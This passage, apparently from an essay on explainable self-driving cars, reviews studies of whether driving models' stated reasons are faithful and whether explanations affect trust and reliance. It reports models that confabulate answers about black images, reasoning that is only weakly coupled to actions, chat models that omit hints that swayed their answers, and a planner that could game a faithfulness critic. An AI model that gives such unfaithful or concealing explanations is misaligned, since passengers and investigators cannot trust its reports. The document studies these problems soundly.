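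Learning to give reasons seems to improve the driving. On difficult recordings, Nvidia measured how far the best of six proposed paths strayed from the path the human driver took. The average error was 0.99 metres for a model trained only on paths and 0.87 metres for one that also learned to give reasons. This doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, because practice at describing hazards may improve how the network processes images, which could improve the path even if the action expert made no use of the words. The survey similarly warns that a faster model may keep the gains from such training but lose the faithfulness.

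### Answers about black images

An explanation of what a car did on a particular street should depend on what was there. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions with reference answers. They asked 12 models what was in view, what would happen next and what the car should do. They then repeated the questions with the images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a crashed camera, and finally with completely black images.

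GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100. The table shows its grades for planning answers and the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving. Those questions had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. Xie and colleagues reported accuracy on them only for models that beat guessing when the images were clear.

| Model | Planning grade, clear images | Planning grade, black images | Correct on moving objects, clear | Correct on moving objects, black |
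|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 73.2 | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 61.3 | 53.4 | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 34.3 | 38.9 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DriveLM | 68.7 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Dolphins | 52.9 | 61.0 | – | – |

GPT-4o's driving advice scored almost as well on this measure when the images it was given were black, and a passenger who heard its answers would have had no way to tell. Dolphins, a model built for driving, scored higher with black images than with real ones. Not every model behaved this way, as the figures for Qwen2-VL and Phi-3 show.

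The models had other clues. A question might mention which camera had picked up an object and where the object was in the frame, and most traffic goes straight ahead. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions because, in the data they started from, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight". LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" whatever the damage.

When a question mentioned the damage, most models gave fewer correct answers, and some replied that they couldn't tell from the image. We would want them to say so even without the hint. A car could add the hint itself, but only if it detected that a camera had failed.

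Only two of the twelve models DriveBench tested, DriveLM and Dolphins, were driving models. The other ten were general-purpose models that are now old. The results also partly reflect the grading, which rewarded sensible-sounding prose. None of the models was driving during the test, so although DriveBench shows that a model can describe a street it hasn't seen, it doesn't show whether a model that steers a car gives the true reason for its steering.

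### Changing the reason and erasing the cause

Alpamayo produces its reason before its path, so researchers can change the reason, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

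They might turn "nudge left" because of a truck on the right into "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They also negated reasons, borrowed them from other scenes, replaced them with rows of dots or deleted them. A network may react to new wording even when the meaning is the same, so they also reworded each reason without changing what it meant. The effect of the meaning is then

$$\Delta=D(\text{path}_{\text{changed}},\text{path}_{\text{original}})-D(\text{path}_{\text{reworded}},\text{path}_{\text{original}})$$

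where *D* is a measure of how far apart two paths are. If a reversed reason shifted the path by 40 centimetres and a harmless rewording shifted it by 30, the meaning would get credit for only 10.

In all the models and on both sets of driving data, changing the meaning of the reason had a small effect on the path compared with blanking the cameras.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison can still matter on the road. If the cameras show a pedestrian, we want the car to slow down even when someone has doctored the text to describe a clear road. Some disregard for the text is therefore good for safety, and it weakens only the claim that the car acts on the reasons it gives.

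The reasons could still be true, because a faithful answer only has to name the cause of the decision. If a pedestrian causes the network both to brake and to produce the word "pedestrian", the explanation is right even though the word had no effect on the braking.

To test for this, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had cited and ran the model again, for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. If a model's stated reason for slowing is a pedestrian, but it slows just as much after the researchers erase her, either she wasn't the cause or something else would have slowed the car anyway. They conclude from the two kinds of test that the models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving.

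Another study, *VLADriveBench*, reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that it tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator and found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's doesn't. The ORION result makes sense because its planner receives an internal summary instead of the reasoning text. The disagreement about Alpamayo-1.5 may be due to how the studies measured the effect. A change that looks small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras could still make a car slow down instead of holding its speed, and small changes can add up as a simulated car keeps driving. For now, a stated reason from Alpamayo-1.5 is a hint about why it acted, and an investigator shouldn't rely on it without another test.

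*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand causes on the road. It separates things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that soon could, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and things that don't matter, such as a parked car out of the way. This is a good distinction to test, because a model that only produces plausible reasons can always cite the pedestrian, even when the pedestrian isn't yet affecting the car.

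The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance, which was roughly 46% because most questions were yes-or-no. Chembu and colleagues also had models predict the car's path after an imagined change, such as the light turning red. Models that did well on the questions did no better on the paths, and most either changed the path too much or predicted it as if nothing had changed. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between the two tasks. AI models also helped produce the paths counted as correct, since nobody can observe what a driver would have done if the light had been red.

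A reason can also mislead by leaving something out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These were not driving models, and newer models may mention such hints more often. But a car could similarly cite a cyclist who affected its path and omit a shadow that affected it more. Erasing only the objects the car cites wouldn't reveal the shadow's effect.

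One response is to train for faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a driving planner on about 100,000 scenes, with part of the reward coming from Pinocchio, a critic that scores how faithful the planner's reasoning is. The planner could learn to score well with Pinocchio without being fully faithful. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking what the car says against its path while it is driving. This could catch a car that says it will stop and then accelerates, but not one that slows because of a shadow and says it slowed for a pedestrian.

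### Getting the answer from a simulator

Another approach is to have a program rerun the planner with something changed, such as a road user removed or a speed altered, and build the answer from how the plan changes. The answer then doesn't rely on the network's explanation of its own behavior.

In *Cars that Explain*, Balint Gyevnar sketched a car that explains its decisions to passengers. In one example, a passenger asks why it was safe to turn left in front of an approaching car. The answer is that the other car was probably giving way to a third vehicle, which left a gap. Gyevnar wanted to use a planner that predicts both its chosen manoeuvre and the alternatives, so that an explanation could compare them. He also insisted that explanations be faithful to the process they explain.

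Gyevnar and colleagues later built systems that do more of this automatically. CEMA (2024) goes back to a moment before the action, simulates many ways events could have unfolded from there, and looks for the factors that made the action more likely. AXIS (2025) adds a language model that queries the simulator. The model can test what would happen if a particular road user were gone or did something else, run further tests after seeing the result, and then write an explanation based on the results.

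Suppose a robotaxi slows from 30 to 18 miles per hour on a street with a parked van, a cyclist approaching the van and a pedestrian on the pavement. The passenger asks, "Why did you slow down?" Some planners, including Alpamayo's, start from random noise and can produce different paths for the same scene, so the program runs every version of the scene 100 times. The figures in this example are invented.

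| Version of the scene | Runs in which the car slows | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96 | – |
| Cyclist removed | 7 | 89 |
| Van removed | 9 | 87 |
| Pedestrian removed | 95 | 1 |

Removing either the cyclist or the van nearly always prevents the slowing, so the car slowed because both were there. The answer might be "The cyclist was about to move out around the parked van." The differences for the van and the cyclist add up to more than 100 because each run in which the slowing depended on both is counted once for each. The pedestrian made almost no difference, though a language model with only the camera images might well have mentioned her.

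If the passenger then asks whether the car would have slowed for a cyclist further away, the program can move the cyclist and run the scene again. The passenger chooses the question, and the answer comes from the planner's own behaviour. If the simulation is accurate, this nearly meets the full definition of a queryable car.

The simulation can give the wrong answer. In AlpaSim, the simulator Nvidia used to test Alpamayo-R1, other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the program removed the van there, the cyclist would still swing out as if to pass it, and the car would still slow down. The program would wrongly report that the van was irrelevant. A better simulator would predict that the cyclist rides straight on, but the answer would then depend on how well it predicts cyclists' movements.

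Networks that work directly from images raise another problem. Someone has to erase the cyclist from the pictures, and the network may react to a shadow or reflection left behind. Manalu and colleagues chose an erasing tool that also removes such traces, and threw out scenes where some were still visible, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. Even a clean edit may look unlike any image the network was trained on.

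As with CW-Net, the answers are faithful only to the planner that the program runs, so that must be the planner that was driving the car. If the simulated car doesn't slow down in the example's unchanged runs, then the planner, the sensor data or the simulator doesn't match what happened on the road, and the program shouldn't answer. This check would catch a simulator that had left out a nonexistent pedestrian that the car's software had detected. But a simulator that passes may still be wrong about the changed scenes.

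Finally, a simulation tests only the changes that someone thinks to make. For Pomerleau's network, someone would have had to think of removing the grass. A language model that writes up the results can also misreport them, so the passenger or an investigator should be able to see the simulation runs.

### What Waymo's assistant may say

In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong found the instructions for an unreleased passenger assistant in the code of Waymo's app. The assistant ran on Gemini, Google's language model. Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025) reproduces her 24 December post announcing the find.

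The instructions forbade the assistant to discuss the car's driving decisions. According to Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, it was never to "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" the car's actions in real time. The ban also covered accidents, videos and news reports. If a passenger asked about one of these, the assistant had to decline and offer a general assurance about safety. It could still answer general questions, such as how the car detects the road. A Waymo spokesperson said that the company was always trying out features and that some might never reach riders.

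The assistant did reach riders, as a beta feature of Waymo's new Ojai vehicles that *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) announced in July. Passengers can use it to change the temperature, learn about Waymo or ask the car to pull over, but it runs separately from the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the assistant and the driving system as entirely independent. Neither announcement mentions the ban, so it is unclear whether it still applies.

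The ban is sensible for an assistant with no driving data. It could only guess why the car braked, and DriveBench shows how convincing such guesses can be. A passenger might repeat a guess to the police after a crash, or stop worrying about a real fault because the explanation sounded reasonable. Waymo also has an obvious legal interest in keeping a chatbot from admitting fault for a collision it knows nothing about. The ban also prevents the assistant from giving explanations that flatter the company. In 2018, Communications of the ACM warned that when a self-driving car kills someone, its maker will be tempted to offer explanations that are plausible instead of accurate.

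The ban has drawbacks, though. A passenger whose car has just braked hard may reasonably ask why, and a refusal may worry her more. The wording also forbids the assistant to explain or confirm anything even if Waymo later gives it accurate data, which would protect the company but leave the passenger worse off.

Instructing the assistant to reassure passengers is harder to defend than instructing it to stay silent about the car's mistakes. If a nervous passenger said, "That seems close", the assistant was supposed to reply that the car sees all around it and keeps a safe distance from everything it sees. But the assistant couldn't know whether the car had just passed too close to something, and it would be vouching for the car's safety at the moment when a passenger might have spotted a mistake. Waymo's overall record may well justify confidence, but it doesn't show whether that particular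 pass was safe.

Waymo could keep the ban but have the assistant say instead that it has no access to the driving data and offer to call rider support, which its instructions already allow. If Waymo later connects the assistant to a tool that can rerun the drive, its lawyers may still disagree, but most of the reasons for silence will no longer apply.

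## Whether explanations make people trust a car more

Under its draft instructions, Waymo's assistant would reassure nervous passengers without explaining the car's driving. Supporters of cars that passengers can question expect true explanations to reassure passengers too, and to give them a better reason to feel reassured. For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether explanations reassure people, mostly by playing them explanations in simulators and videos and then asking how much they trust the car.

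### Ninety studies in one number

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI system, which they picked from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 0.194, with a slightly different interval.)

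Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. Here that is

$$0.196^2\approx 0.038$$

or about 4%, which makes the relationship sound weaker than it is. Suppose researchers gave explanations to half the people in an experiment and got a correlation of this size. If trust followed a bell curve in both halves, a random person with an explanation would trust the system more than a random person without one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean that explanations made no difference. A carmaker would be glad of that, but plenty of people with explanations would still trust the car less than people without them.

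The narrow interval describes only the average, and results vary a lot between studies. About 78% of that variation is more than chance would produce. Atf and Lewis's estimate of how much the true correlation varies implies that it should fall between roughly 0 and 0.4 in 95% of settings. Adding explanations to a new system could therefore raise trust by about twice the average amount, or not at all.

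The average doesn't show that explanations cause trust, either. If a study asks the same people how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis report one figure for all designs, so we can't tell how much of it comes from experiments that added or removed explanations. In 30 of the 90 studies, researchers measured trust through interviews or observation, which are hard to turn into a correlation. And because the search covered only computer science, it probably missed much of the research on drivers, some of which appeared in transport and design journals.

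### A warning or a reason

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put drivers in a simulated car that could brake by itself, and varied the message they got just before it did. One message described the action ("The car is braking"), another gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third gave both. Drivers preferred the reason alone. The description alone led to poor driving. Getting both led to the safest driving, but it also gave drivers more negative feelings. (Nissan supported the research, according to Koo and colleagues' acknowledgements.)

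A carmaker that chose between these messages by asking drivers how they felt would have picked the one giving only the reason, and its customers would have driven less safely than they could have. It's unclear how far this applies to robotaxis, whose passengers don't drive and so could be given the message they prefer.

Later experiments produced conflicting results on whether explanations raise trust. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) noted in *Look Who's Talking Now* that the results showing increased trust came from cars that explained an action before taking it. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, the car gave its explanation after asking the driver to take over. Participants felt they understood the system better but didn't trust it significantly more.

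So Du and colleagues varied the timing. Thirty-two people sat in a stationary Nissan surrounded by projected roads and took four automated drives of six to eight minutes, each with three surprises, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road. The four drives differed as follows:

- The car gave no explanation.
- It explained each action seven seconds before taking it.
- It explained each action within a second afterwards.
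- It gave its reason in advance and then asked the driver to approve the action.

Trust ratings were significantly higher when the explanation came before the car acted than on each of the other three drives. When Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives together, the advantage over the drive without an explanation disappeared. They conclude that providing an explanation isn't enough to raise trust. But this average combines a timing that seems to work with one that doesn't, so it is weak evidence about either.

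Anxiety was about the same on all four drives. An earlier experiment had found that advance explanations made drivers less anxious. Du and colleagues suggest that those drivers had more to worry about because they were still partly in control. Their own participants had no driving to do, and their anxiety averaged only 2.6 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for explanations to lower it.

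Participants' questionnaire answers showed less trust in the car when it asked for approval than when it only explained in advance. They also thought it less intelligent, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide on its own. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put the two about level. The questionnaire asked about qualities such as competence and predictability, which may not have matched what participants meant by trust.

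The timing result should be treated with caution. Each drive had different surprises, so the "before" drive may have been more reassuring for reasons unrelated to timing. Also, a message seven seconds ahead is a warning as well as an explanation, and none of the drives gave a warning alone. "Slowing down" might have worked just as well as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

The result also slightly weakens the case for letting passengers question the car, because a passenger who wants to know why it braked usually asks afterwards. I wouldn't read too much into that, though.

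The drivers in this experiment hadn't asked anything, and someone who has just been startled may value an explanation more than someone who wasn't wondering about anything. Explanations seem to work best before the event, which is when people would ask what the car would do, but the experiment didn't test such questions.

### How much to say

More detail doesn't reliably bring more trust. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations designed for three levels of situation awareness, which are usually defined as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Explanations designed for the second level produced the most trust but also took more mental effort.

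A contrastive answer, which explains why an agent did one thing instead of another, can be much shorter than a full one. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether people trust contrastive answers more than full ones. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent chooses its actions using explicit goals, conditions and preferences, so a program can read the explanation directly from the agent's plan. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. The explanation of why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

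Winikoff then ran an online survey about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed responses from 104 people, who read full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. People who got no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and their trust did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

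With only about 35 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations. But in two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. A longer list of reasons also gives people more to disagree with.

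Winikoff chose the alternatives that the explanations addressed, and the survey participants asked no questions of their own. In one scenario, the explanation covered why a robot used a spatula instead of tossing a pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, as a queryable system would.

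The driving experiments have the same gap. Researchers decided what the car would explain and when, so the experiments tested unprompted explanations rather than answers to people's questions. Answers might build more trust, since a person who asks wants to know and chose when to ask, but they might build less if she is asking because the car has already alarmed her.

### When to keep quiet

Explanations that nobody asked for can be a nuisance. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people wearing virtual-reality headsets in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car, where they watched the road or used a phone. On some rides, an assistant announced every event immediately. On others, it followed a preset plan, announcing an emergency vehicle at once, waiting 20 seconds before reporting a later arrival time, and saying nothing about a pedestrian whom the passenger could see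 crossing.

Passengers found the selective assistant much less of an interruption, rating it 2.14 out of 7 against 3.71. They trusted the assistants' decisions to speak or stay silent almost equally, at 4.96 and 4.95, but that question did not measure trust in the car. On a broader trust questionnaire after each set of rides, they scored the selective assistant higher, at 5.08 against 4.66, though the difference could be due to chance.

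The averages match, but the results differed between events. Speaking immediately scored about a quarter of a point higher for trust on the three important events, while the selective plan scored higher by about the same amount on the three minor ones. The difference was not significant for any single event, but the overall pattern did depend on importance. One passenger wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and so treated the announcement as evidence about the car.

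People who already trusted self-driving cars gave the selective assistant higher trust ratings (a correlation of 0.72), while those with less trust tended to prefer hearing about everything. Explanations are meant to win over this less trusting group, who may want more of them than a typical passenger does. A company that tunes its assistant to the average customer could therefore lose them.

Passengers who can't see need explanations of things that sighted passengers can see for themselves. The blind and low-vision passengers in Ma and colleagues' van wanted information in layers during the ride, and preferred a voice to vibration or other signals they could feel. They also wanted some control and wanted the car to respect their competence. These findings come from discussions without a comparison group, so they show what passengers said they needed, not what raised their trust. The researchers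 played them a Waymo promotional video before the ride, which may have contributed to their high initial faith in the technology.

### When the explanation is wrong

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) varied a simulated car's explanations while keeping its driving the same. In the study, 232 people, most of them young, watched short videos of the car handling situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a flat tyre. Each person watched nine situations three times. In the pedestrian example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and a third described the car as merging right because of a cyclist when it was slowing down.

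| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell even though the driving never changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The drop may be reasonable, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could wrongly predict where she will go next, even if it brakes correctly this time. Participants also lost more confidence when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash if it had taken it.

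This loss of confidence is justified only if the explanation comes from the perception and planning systems that control the car, because only then is a mistake in it evidence about the driving. A mistake by a separate assistant with no driving data, like Waymo's, is evidence only about the assistant. The people watching the videos had no way to know which kind of explanation they were hearing, and most passengers wouldn't either.

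Because every video had an explanation, the experiment can't show that correct explanations made people more comfortable than no explanation would have. Watching the same drive three times also made the errors easy to notice. On a real street, a passenger might not notice a wrong explanation, particularly a plausible one, and would then probably trust the car as much as if the explanation had been true.

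Risk mattered as well as correctness. When people rated a situation one point riskier, about 7 percentage points fewer were willing to rely on the car. When they rated it one point harder to drive, about 6 percentage points more were willing to. Perhaps people are happy to hand over a fiddly job like parallel parking, but not a dangerous one. A wrong reason also reduced comfort more in difficult situations and less in risky ones, which is harder to explain. Risky situations were usually difficult too, so it's hard to separate the two effects.

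A faithful explanation can lower trust by revealing the car's mistakes. If a car mistakes a van for a bus but still drives correctly, an engineer would want to know, while a passenger might only find it unsettling. Omeiza and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this by comparing abstract explanations with specific ones that exposed perception errors. The level of detail had no significant effect on how safe passengers felt, but their wish to take control did differ between the abstract explanations and the specific ones with the most errors. This is some evidence, though not strong, that exposing errors unsettles people.

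This gives carmakers a reason to prefer vague explanations. "Vehicle ahead" is correct whether the vehicle is a van or a bus, so passengers will rarely notice a mistake. The missing detail often doesn't matter, but in the Tempe crash, the software's changing labels for Elaine Herzberg were an early sign of trouble. A display that showed only "object ahead" would have hidden those changes.

### A percentage that no software calculated

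In Luo, Yu and colleagues' *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people wearing virtual-reality headsets tried to cross a street at night as a driverless car approached. In some trials, a screen on the front of the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the others, the car had no screen and conveyed high or low confidence by how unevenly it braked.

People trusted the car more when it signalled high confidence. One participant would cross at 90% but wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. Four mistook the percentage for the battery level. People also trusted the car more when it showed its confidence on a screen than when it signalled it through uneven braking, but the cars without a screen sped up again partway through stopping, which would make most pedestrians wary. Every trial included a confidence signal, so the experiment doesn't show that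 signalling a confidence level raises trust compared with giving no signal.

The car stopped every time, and the researchers chose the percentages only to make a clear contrast. If a real car's software were only 20% confident, waiting would be wise. But a company could print 90% on all its cars and might win just as much trust, and a trust questionnaire would not show whether the number was accurate.

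The other driving experiments share this weakness. Du and colleagues' car always acted reasonably, and Kaufman and colleagues' car always drove correctly, so a higher trust score looks like an improvement. The same messages might raise the score just as much in a car that drives well except around cyclists, since passengers wouldn't discover the fault until the car met one.

Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust empowerment", giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide, from "trust enforcement", selecting information to make them trust. Their analysis counts both as trust, so the correlation of 0.196 may partly reflect information selected to win people's trust. They also quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who point out that understanding a model may lead people to distrust it.

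An explanation should sometimes make people trust a car less. CW-Net's dashboard apparently made a safety driver more cautious about a planner that would have hit a cyclist. His caution would have counted against the dashboard on a questionnaire that asked only how much he trusted the car.

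## Whether explanations help people judge when to trust

Researchers can't tell from a safety driver's trust score alone whether low trust in the planner is justified. To find out, they have to record whether the system was right each time someone followed or overruled it, which driving experiments have rarely done. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI gives advice about something like a loan or an apartment price, and a person makes the final decision.

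### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish overreliance, which is accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Ben, who overruled his car more or less at random, made 18 errors of each kind, while Ana made 2 of each.

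Some experiments have people decide before they see the advice and then let them change their minds. Only the disagreements count, because someone who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it at all. This gives two rates:

$$\text{right advice taken}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{wrong advice resisted}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

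A perfect judge would score 100% on both taking right advice and resisting wrong advice. Someone who switches to the advice at random 60% of the time would take 60% of the right advice and resist 40% of the wrong advice. These two scores add up to 100% at any rate of random switching. An explanation that only makes people more compliant raises the first score and lowers the second, so an explanation improves their judgement only if it raises the total.

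Final accuracy on its own can be misleading. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but used AIs that were much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI did so 87% of the time. Suppose an explanation persuades people to hand over an extra share δ of their decisions, chosen at random, to an AI with accuracy *a*, when their own accuracy is *h*. Their accuracy then changes by

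$$\delta\,(a-h)$$

Letting the AI judge another 10% of the hotel reviews would raise accuracy by about 3.6 points, even if nobody understood the explanation. If the AI and the people are equally accurate, accepting the AI's answers blindly doesn't raise accuracy, so any improvement has to come from better judgement about when to accept them.

### Explanations persuade when the AI is wrong, too

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs that were about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the most influential words or, for the logic questions, a short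 argument.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when shown the AI's confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation of its answer. The small difference between the last two could easily be chance. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each of these effects was larger than the overall difference, but they nearly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

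With the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes and so learned to be wary of it. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn. A driver whose car rarely makes mistakes gets much less practice at spotting them.

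Explanations may have added little because people could already see from the AI's confidence percentage where to be careful. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI got 7 wrong among the 25 it was least confident about, and only 1 wrong among the other 25. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in doubtful cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't tell people whether it is wrong.

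Explanations written by a person did no better, so clumsy wording probably wasn't the problem. But the AI's highlights came from a post hoc method that only approximates a network's behaviour, so they may not have been faithful to it. People might judge better if they could see exactly how the system worked.

### A fully visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some saw these amounts, while others saw only the prediction. The model used two features for some people and eight for others. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation changed.

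People who could see inside the model had the most faithful explanation possible, the model itself. Those who could see inside the two-feature version were better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw inside the model could have spotted the problem from that figure, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

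Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw inside it corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing inside the model essentially disappeared.

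The finding about large mistakes depends heavily on one apartment, which the researchers invented. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw inside the model departed from its prediction about as much as people who didn't. Participants in the first two experiments were paid \$2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to study the numbers.

Even so, the result matters for CW-Net, whose concepts helped people predict what a car would do. People who saw the two-feature model were also better at predicting what the model would do, but they were worse at correcting its biggest mistake.

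### What hundreds of experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

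The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 units. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 units. One team used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one task, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In another, they recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement.

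If that is right, drivers will find it harder to judge a car as it becomes better at driving than they are, and an explanation won't make up for the skill they lack. But cars can make mistakes that people wouldn't. An ordinary driver would have seen at once that Pomerleau's Humvee was leaving the road, so people can still catch some mistakes made by a car that drives better than they do.

The newest analysis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The latest run covers 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 units) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35). This time, the improvement over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

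That gain can't show that explanations improved anyone's judgement. If the AI was better than the people, an explanation that only made them follow it more often would have produced the same gain, as δ(*a* − *h*) shows. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat the comparison as exploratory, because they didn't correct for testing many factors at once and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They report no matching effect on how people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone.

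### Letting people ask

In nearly all of this research, people received explanations without asking for them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to testing a system people can question (XAI is short for explainable AI). In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, saw an AI's advice on each and could then change their answers. The AI was right about seven of the ten.

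One group got no explanations. A second could use a dashboard to see which details of an application had mattered most, what smallest change would have reversed the AI's advice, and what it would have advised for a different applicant. A third chose the same kinds of question from menus in a chat. A fourth used a version of this chat that steered them towards the details they had said were important. The fifth could type any question to an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4 and could use the same explanation tools.

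| Explanation | Right advice taken | Wrong advice resisted | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with menus | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steered chat | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. Only the group that used the chat with menus followed significantly more correct advice than the group without explanations. The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance, and every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

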